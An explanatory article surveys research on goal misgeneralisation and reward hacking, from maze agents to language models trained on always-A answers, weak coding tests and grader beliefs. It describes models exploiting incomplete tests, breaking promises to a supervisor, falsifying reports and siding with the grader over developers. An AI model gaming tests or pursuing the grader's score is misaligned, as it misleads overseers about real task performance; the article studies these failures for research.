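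This improved the return in fully random mazes for regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, most at size 4. It didn't help at sizes 1 or 8. The paper describes one agent per method for each region, so the result at size 8 and some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

The failure at size 1 follows from the design. GPT-4's preferences came from mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the mouse trained only in mazes with the cheese in the corner. In those mazes, a reward model that gives higher rewards for reaching the cheese also rewards going to the corner, just as the game does. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this by continuing the training in the new levels.

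Both methods are several years old, and the second is especially outdated because it relied on GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. A current model would be a far better judge. At size 1, however, even a perfect judge would have nothing to correct unless the mouse also trained in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

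## Training language models on a correct but ambiguous reward

The perfect-proxy design carries over to language models with few changes. A prompt replaces the level, and the model's written response replaces the moves. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The experimenter gives the training prompts some feature that always accompanies the correct answer, then tests the model on prompts where it no longer does.

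Shah and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test in 2022, without any reward training. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for expressions with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fits all ten examples as well as the intended rule does. However, the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, which was some evidence against asking a needless question.

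### The right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart to CoinRun. They took school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and had a language model write three plausible wrong answers to each, based on common mistakes, which produced 1,266 four-option training questions. They made two versions of this training set, identical except that the correct answer is always option A in one and randomly placed in the other. The reward is correct in both versions.

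They trained the models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a relative of PPO. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In the first stage of training, the model gave only a letter. In the second it gave a letter followed by its reasoning, and in the third it gave its reasoning before the letter. The reward depended on the format and the chosen letter, not on the quality of the reasoning.

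Mishra and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. A model that always chooses A should get about 25% of these right.

After always-A training, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions where it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. After the same training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time, compared with 67% and 33% after training on shuffled answers. The larger Qwen models kept their high accuracy and showed little preference for A. The standard error of an accuracy over 135 questions is at most 4.3 percentage points, so sampling noise can't explain the large drops, though it could explain small differences between models.

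The letter-only stage may have made the model more likely to learn the shortcut, because a small model often fails a word problem when it can't write out the steps, but it can always write "A". Repeating the experiment without that stage would show how much it contributed.

### Why some models resist

A simplified model of training offers one possible explanation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy *i* has weight w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ e^(η_j) and earns an average reward r_i. If training adjusts the numbers η to increase the overall average reward r̄, then

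dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄).

Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. If two policies both earn the maximum, the one that starts with the larger weight grows faster, so its lead increases.

Suppose a weak model guesses 70% of the time, chooses A by habit 20% of the time and solves the problem 10% of the time. If the answer is always A, guessing earns 0.25 on average and the other two policies earn 1, so the average reward is 0.475. The η for "always A" then rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.525 = 0.105, twice as fast as the η for solving the problem. In a strong model that solves the problem 80% of the time and chooses A by habit 5% of the time, the same reward reinforces solving sixteen times as fast as choosing A by habit.

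These figures are invented, and real training also changes the policies. Model size doesn't reliably predict the outcome either, since Llama 3.1-8B was the second-largest model in the experiment and still collapsed. An experimenter could check the explanation by measuring, before training, how often each model solves the problems or favours A, and then testing whether these rates predict the outcome.

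Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture deliberately. They trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters who answer school science questions. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model learned to imitate each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A-labelled questions only. Over five seeds, average accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on B-labelled questions instead reversed the pattern.

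The questions were the same under both labels, so the model almost certainly had not forgotten the science. The reward had selected the character Alice, who refuses B-labelled questions. But the researchers did not include a third character who answers under both labels, and an ordinary model would probably resemble that character most. The experiment therefore shows that correct rewards on one kind of prompt can ruin performance on another, but it does not show how often this happens when nobody has deliberately set it up.

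### Right reasoning, wrong letter

A model that chooses A nearly every time may still be able to do the maths, and its written reasoning can help show whether it can. In one test question, a juice box costs 4 dollars, a second costs 5 dollars more than the first, and a third costs 7 dollars more than the first. The question asks how much more the third costs than the second. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out 11 − 9 = 2, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was 3.

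Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling* and report the share of test questions where the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option. They measure it with a numeric check, which compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and by having another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. The table gives averages over seeds for five of the ten models.

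| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

The two measures disagree most about Qwen2.5-3B. A model that always chooses A is wrong on about 75% of the questions, so the judge's 66% would mean that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning had solved most of the problems it answered wrongly. The numeric check may be too strict, since it misses correct reasoning that ends with another number, for example because the model restates an option. The judge may be too lenient, since it finds decoupling in 31% of Gemma 3 1B's responses even after shuffled training, which gave the model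 no reason to override its own reasoning. Comparing each model with its shuffled counterpart removes some of this error, and both measures still rise sharply for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. A person could settle more of the disagreement by reading a sample of responses on which the measures differ.

Decoupling gives better evidence of skill than most maze experiments do. A mouse that heads for the corner may be unable to recognise cheese, whereas a model that works out the price difference has done nearly all of the intended task and only has to find the matching letter. It is therefore much easier to show that the model is capable of the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

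A low rate of decoupling can have different causes. Qwen2.5-14B has a low rate because it mostly didn't take the shortcut. A weaker model might have a low rate because it can't solve the problems, or because it adjusts its reasoning to justify A. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the correct option was A in every example in the prompt, and the models wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern.

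A correct final answer can also come with reasoning the designer would not want to reinforce. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner found that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to exploit flawed rewards. About a third of the reasoning traces included a stated intention to pass the tests.

### Other subjects

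To find out how far the shortcut spreads, Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, covering biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72–80% of them after always-A training, depending on the seed, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. In one Qwen2.5-3B run, the rate rose from 34% to 82%. With 50 questions the standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points, so the increases are real for these runs, but the exact rates are uncertain.

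The researchers also asked each model to choose a career, with "killing people" for money as option A and honest work as option B. Across 50 sampled responses per model, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing 84% of the time after always-A training, compared with 4% for the original model.

The 84% rate fell to zero when the researchers swapped the two options, so the model was choosing by position rather than content. The 84% therefore does not show that maths training had corrupted the model's values. Qwen2.5-3B showed a weaker effect, choosing killing in 26% of responses when it was option A, while most of the larger models stayed near zero. Sampling one question 50 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, so the 84% may not apply to other moral choices, or even to another wording of this one.

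### Retraining on shuffled answers

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps on the shuffled maths questions. Some recovered almost completely. In Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's decoupling rate fell from 66% to under 1%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the numeric rate was still 18% on average and varied widely between seeds.

Some runs that recovered in maths still favoured option A on other questions. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and two Llama 3.2-3B runs chose it on 76% and 72%. When option A was killing as a career, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose it in 70% of responses.

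The retraining data may explain this. The shuffled questions contradict "always choose A" three times out of four, but all of them are about maths. A model that solves maths problems and chooses A in every other subject would earn full reward, so this narrower rule is again a perfect proxy. Similarly, the mouse that looked for cheese only within a familiar region of the maze followed a narrow rule that its training did not contradict. Adding a few shuffled questions from other subjects to the retraining would test this explanation.

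Retraining also helps test whether a model had lost its skill, because quick retuning is evidence of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition. But to judge whether 200 steps is quick, we need a comparison, such as the number of steps the original model needs to reach the same accuracy.

### A cue for the search tool

A misleading cue can affect which tool a language model uses. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. They rewarded only correct final answers. In some runs, every factual question began with a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. The researchers then tested the model on the same school maths problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones.

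The searches barely reduced accuracy, which was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. These prompts therefore hardly count as distinguishing levels under the definition based on lost reward. If the designer also wants to avoid needless searches, the original reward left out part of the intended goal. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the needless searches almost disappeared.

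In separate runs, Yang and colleagues attached tags that suggested Python code to the maths problems, but these tags produced little extra use of Python on factual questions. Accuracy on factual questions rose during training while accuracy on maths stayed flat, so they conclude that a model forms a shortcut only around a tool it has learned to use well. But competence may not explain the difference, because before training the model already solved about 58% of the harder maths problems and only about 25% of the factual questions. The model may instead link a cue to whatever behaviour training is currently strengthening. That would also fit the finding that the larger Qwen models, which had less left to learn, resisted always choosing A, but neither experiment tests it directly.

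The researchers also varied how reliably a cue, an instruction about the answer's format, indicated a factual question. When at least 80% of the prompts with this cue were factual questions, the cue raised the rate of needless searches on the harder maths problems by 12 to 22 percentage points. At 70% or below, the increase was at most about 2 points. The proxy thus persisted even when a fifth of the cued prompts were exceptions, a larger share than it withstood in the maze experiments, perhaps because a needless search had so little downside. Each condition had only one seed, so repeating the runs might shift the threshold.

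### A goal or a habit?

Mishra and colleagues describe "always choose A" as goal misgeneralisation, but it could also be a reflex. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires behaviour that looks more like pursuing a goal than like a reflex. Multiple-choice questions make this almost impossible to judge, because a model with the goal "select A" and a model with the reflex "write A" give the same response to every question.

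Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices doesn't resolve it, because the result depends on how many goals the experimenter lists. Suppose a model chooses A ten times in a row. Averaged over possible error rates, this sequence has a probability of 1/11 under the goal "select A" and 1/286 under a device that reacts to each question in the same way. If the list contains 26 equally weighted goals, the probability under the goal explanation is also 1/286. The model counts as an agent if the list is shorter and as a device if it is longer.

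Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, and the decoupled responses appear to meet its conditions. But Shah and colleagues also require the other task to be non-trivial, and choosing A takes no more skill than staying at a wall. By that stricter standard, the experiment shows that the model learned a shortcut but leaves open whether it has a goal.

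The test would be more informative if selecting A took some work. The experimenter could require the model to use a tool several times before submitting an answer, with a different sequence of steps for each question. If a model completed unfamiliar steps in order to submit A, its choice would be hard to describe as a reflex. Listing the options in reverse order would also help, because A was always the first option in these tests, and the models may have learned to choose the first option rather than A.

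### The grader or the developer

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for something closer to a goal than a fixed trick. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's responses. As long as the grader rewards only what the developer wants, "satisfy the grader" is a perfect proxy for the intended goal. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that had only learned a fixed trick would not change its behaviour when those beliefs changed.

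Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training instead:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.

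2. Write a matching set with the two preferences exchanged.

3. Train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same tasks.

4. Subtract the rate of the behaviour in the copy that believes the grader opposes it from the rate in the copy that believes the grader favours it. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the rates were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Results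 were similar in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

The documents might have affected the later checkpoint more regardless of their content. To check this, the researchers set other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other on coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the differences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that model, which is plausible but means that the validation was incomplete.

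This is much better evidence of a goal than a constant preference for A, because the late checkpoint changed its behaviour to suit a new belief about how to earn reward. But it is weaker evidence about perfect proxies, because every reward in the answer-position experiment was known to be correct, and nobody controlled for this in the o3 run. If the o3 graders sometimes rewarded behaviour the developers didn't want, satisfying the grader would have earned more reward than doing what the developers intended, so training would have directly favoured satisfying the grader.

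## Using an imperfect proxy as the training reward

If a grader sometimes rewards behaviour that the designer doesn't want, the training reward is itself the proxy, and the agent can pursue it without misgeneralising. To study this problem, researchers train the agent on the flawed score, called the *proxy reward*. They also calculate a *true reward*, which measures the intended goal, but don't train on it.

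If the designer rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, training on levels with the cheese elsewhere no longer discourages it from going to the corner. The mouse gets full reward in those levels without getting any cheese, and more training makes it do so more reliably.

### What each diagnosis predicts

| Diagnosis | Training reward, training levels | Intended goal, training levels | Training reward, test levels | Intended goal, test levels |
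|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | High | Low | Low |
| Capability failure | High | High | Low | Low |
| Flawed reward, flaw already matters in training | High | Low, often after an early rise | High | Low |
| Flawed reward, flaw matters only in the test | High | High | High | Low |

An experimenter can tell a flawed reward from a misgeneralised goal by running the original reward code on the test episodes. Distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from capability failure requires the further checks described earlier, such as measuring the proxy return.

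A flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal can also occur together. A coding model might learn a trick that passes one weak set of tests, then fail a different weak set where the trick doesn't work. The drop in its scores would look like goal misgeneralisation, but its poor performance on the intended task during training would show that the reward was also flawed.

### How often true reward peaks and falls

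*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens to reward functions. They used environments small enough to solve by direct calculation, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, so the quirks of neural networks did not affect the results.

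In each environment they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to produce ten proxy rewards, some close to the true reward and some nearly unrelated to it.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the gap between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. They first remove any differences between the arrows that can't affect which policy is better. An angle of 0° then means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At 90°, a step that raises the proxy as steeply as possible leaves the true reward unchanged, as long as the environment doesn't restrict the step.

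*Optimisation pressure* is how strictly the policy maximises the proxy. In one version, the researchers rewarded random behaviour with a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, and defined the pressure as λ = e^(−α). At a pressure near 0 the policy acts almost at random, and near 1 it is almost optimal for the proxy. A second way of adding randomness gave similar results.

The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The falls were larger when the angle was wider and when the agent gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

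The 19.3% figure depends on which environments and random rewards the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate for real training. It also counts every fall in true return, however slight, and small falls were much more common than large ones. In the other four fifths of cases, maximising the flawed reward never lowered the true return below an earlier peak, although the final policy could still be far from the best one.

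### Why the fall happens

An invented example illustrates the geometry. A mouse has six minutes to fetch cheese and ring a bell. Each piece of cheese takes two minutes and each ring takes one, and the mouse can ring the bell at most four times. The true reward is 1 for each piece of cheese, and the proxy reward adds 1 for each ring.

| Stage | Cheese | Rings | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
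| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The six minutes are full | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

At first the mouse has time to spare, and the steepest way to raise the proxy is to do more of both activities equally, which also raises the true reward. Once the six minutes are full, the mouse can raise the proxy further only by giving up cheese, since each piece it gives up frees enough time for two rings. The proxy reward then rises from 4 to 5 while the true reward drops from 2 to 1.

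Karwowski and colleagues generalise this with the *occupancy measure* η, a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its corresponding reward. The environment limits which lists are possible, as the six minutes do here, and the possible lists form a solid with flat faces. A policy that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy uphill moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then slides along it. The true return rises along that first line if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°. On any face the policy reaches, the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true return.

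The proxy also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If the designer believes that the angle between proxy R₁ and true reward is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, the proxy's arrow is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41, and the true reward's is (1, 0), which is 45° away. The threshold is therefore 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The first stretch gains 4 over a distance of 2.83, or 1.41 per unit, so training continues. The second gains 1 over a distance of 2.24, or 0.45 per unit. The rule stops the mouse at two pieces of cheese, where the true reward is highest.

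But suppose the designer had wanted only bells. That reward is also 45° from the proxy, so the rule would stop at the same place, with two rings instead of the possible four. The rule has to allow for every true reward within that angle of the proxy, so it often stops when continuing would have helped.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in randomly generated environments to about 44% in a grid with a cliff. These averages include the many cases in which no fall would have occurred. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and the protection can fail completely if the designer sets it too low. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall is essential.

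A later proposal, *EvalStop* (2026), uses a separate evaluation score instead of the angle. It ends a language model's training run after the score falls a set number of times in a row, and keeps the best saved version. It therefore stops training only after the score has started to fall. It was tested in a simulation of a shared computing platform.

### A coding model trained on weak tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs that appear before performance falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight coding model, on about 3,200 programming-contest problems with GRPO, the method used in the answer-position experiment. The proxy reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The test suite was incomplete and had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete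 suite supplied the true reward.

The pass rate on the weak tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of programs counted as exploits, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the weak tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

They suspected that the model first acquires an ability, which they call PRIME after the paper's title, and only later uses it to exploit the tests. They divide it into three parts:

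- judging whether a program really solves the problem
- predicting whether a limited set of tests would accept it
- explaining how a program could pass such tests without solving the problem.

The researchers measured each part in three ways. First, two other language models scored the reasoning that the model wrote while solving problems, from 0 to 5. Second, the researchers asked the model direct questions about a fixed set of programs, and the same two judges scored its answers. Third, they looked at the model's internal activity just before it answered these questions. At a late checkpoint, they averaged this activity separately for high-scoring and low-scoring answers and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then measured how far the activity at other checkpoints pointed in that direction.

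The table shows when each signal appeared.

| Signal | Direct questions | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctness | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Predicts acceptance by weak tests | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Explains how an exploit works | Step 103 | Step 96 |
| At least 25% of programs are exploits | Step 164 | Step 164 |

The last row shows the model's behaviour, which is the same in both columns. All three abilities appeared at least 60 steps before the model began to exploit the tests regularly.

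The model's comments on a fixed set of exploits changed as well. At step 40, it defended the exploits as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200, it defended them 14% of the time and acknowledged that the output was wrong 74% of the time.

Direct questioning revealed more than the model's written reasoning, which omitted about a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when questioned. The model was not necessarily hiding anything, because it was asked outright whether a program could pass limited tests while failing the task. It had less reason to mention that possibility while solving a problem.

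### How good is the warning?

Beigi and colleagues combined the three parts into one score, the share of known exploits on which the model's answers were rated at least 4 out of 5 for all three. This score reached 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the model began exploiting regularly. They chose 0.35 as a convenient descriptive threshold and report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events, but the number of steps between the two events depends on the threshold.

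A more demanding test is whether the score helps predict future exploits when the current exploit rate is already known. The test used 200 checkpoints from before exploitation became regular. Among those with an exploit rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was 5% if the score had been low, 18% if intermediate and 37% if high. Checkpoints with a low score but an exploit rate already at 15–30% reached only 25%.

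This is a substantial difference, but the score and exploitation both rise during training, so a high score may partly indicate that a checkpoint comes from later in a run. The researchers could check this by testing whether the score improves a forecast that already includes the step number. The checkpoints also share an environment with the same three weaknesses, so the forecast might be less accurate in other environments. Calculating the score also requires a collection of known exploits, which a designer worried about unknown weaknesses wouldn't have.

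The score may also reflect ordinary skill at reviewing code. Comparing the model with one trained on the complete tests from the start would help separate that skill from anything the model learned from the weak tests. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three directions from the model's internal activity, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing a direction linked to coding success instead lowered accuracy to 44%. This is some evidence that the three directions represent more than general coding skill. But removing them also increased ordinary failures, so it would be a poor remedy for the exploits.

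Looking inside the model may be unnecessary for detecting exploits that have already happened. In the LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a probe of internal activity detected exploits almost perfectly but added almost nothing to a simple check of the output. The exploit was a value copied from the prompt, which anyone could see. A forecast made before exploits become common would be more useful, if it also works in other environments.

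Exploitation may not appear as readily in other setups. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with 8% exploits, compared with 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce exploitation through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry exploits over from one problem to another.

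### Changing the tests during training

At about step 180, when 40% of programs were exploits, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. They didn't tell the model about the change.

Some copies trained on tests with two of the three weaknesses repaired. Each moved to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85–91% of its exploits. Each copy's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

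The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. The warning score hardly changed and stayed above 0.7. After 80 steps the researchers brought back the weak tests, and exploits returned to 25% of programs in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

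In a copy trained on random rewards, by contrast, the exploit rate fell to 4–7% and the warning score dropped to about 0.15, near the level of an honest model. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability persists only under a consistent reward. Random rewards might also have damaged the model's other skills, and its coding accuracy at that point would help check this.

### The task, the tests or the scoring process

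The model trained on the imperfect proxy hadn't lost the ability to do the task, since it soon wrote correct programs again once the complete tests supplied the reward. Shah and colleagues treat quick retraining towards the intended goal as evidence that a model already had the capability to pursue it. By the same standard, the fast return of exploits is evidence that the model already had the capability to exploit.

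The model could also explain why limited tests would accept a bad program, so it knew more than one trick for passing the weak tests. But a model can know how a scoring process fails without having the goal of satisfying it. The copy trained on the complete tests kept nearly all of this knowledge but almost stopped using it. In a comparison of several models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest warning score, 0.82, but a lower exploit rate than the other instruction-tuned models.

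Moving to the remaining weakness looks like the behaviour of a model that pursues the score by whatever means work, but the model's weights were still changing. If it already used all three exploits occasionally, training would strengthen the one that still earned reward, even if the model had no general goal of scoring well. A better experiment would change the model's beliefs about the tests and then stop training on the reward. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with o3. They taught copies of it opposite beliefs about the grader, and the copies behaved according to those beliefs. The coding experiment shows in more detail how knowledge of the scoring process develops, but it provides less evidence about whether the model has a high score as its goal.

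Beigi and colleagues also tested each checkpoint on non-coding questions that other researchers had used to detect misaligned answers. The warning score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers between checkpoints. Both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The score rose about 45 steps earlier, but that alone doesn't establish causation.

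### Testing on held-out requirements

The coding experiment detected the fall by using complete tests, but many tasks have no complete test. As a substitute, *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes that the designer write many partial requirements instead of one reward, train on some of them and test on others. Each requirement is a proxy for part of what the designer wants, and has its own error measure, set of situations and maximum acceptable error.

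A self-driving car might be required to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads and to avoid collisions in rare hazards. If performance on the two were averaged into one score, the score could improve because the car got better on ordinary roads, even if it got worse at handling hazards. With a separate limit for each requirement, extra success on one can't make up for failing the other.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is enough. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and the designer wants to reject any model that exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements. The designer draws

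n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

new requirements, tests each on

k = ln 2 / (2γ²)

new examples, and accepts the model only if its average error is within the limit on every requirement. A model that should be rejected then passes with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples. It may also reject a good model, since one whose true error lies exactly at a limit can exceed it by chance.

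The calculation assumes that the designer draws the test requirements independently and doesn't use them to choose or adjust the model. A designer who tests ten checkpoints and keeps the best needs new requirements for the final check, or a calculation that accounts for the selection.

The guarantee also covers only the kinds of requirement the designer might have drawn. If every requirement for the mouse places the cheese in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner will pass all 120. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate the requirements, but warn that this system might share blind spots with the model under test. They give proofs but no experiments, and leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it does well on new ones.

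Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested a simpler version of the idea in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents problems on which cheating was easy, then compared ways of detecting it. A language model judge detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests that the agents had not seen added very little. However, hidden tests of the same program are new examples of one requirement, so the result is weak evidence against holding out whole requirements. It does point to a weakness that hidden tests and held-out requirements share, because an honest bug can cause a failure too.

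If a run fails a held-out requirement, the designer still has to score that run with the original training reward to find out whether it failed because that reward was wrong.
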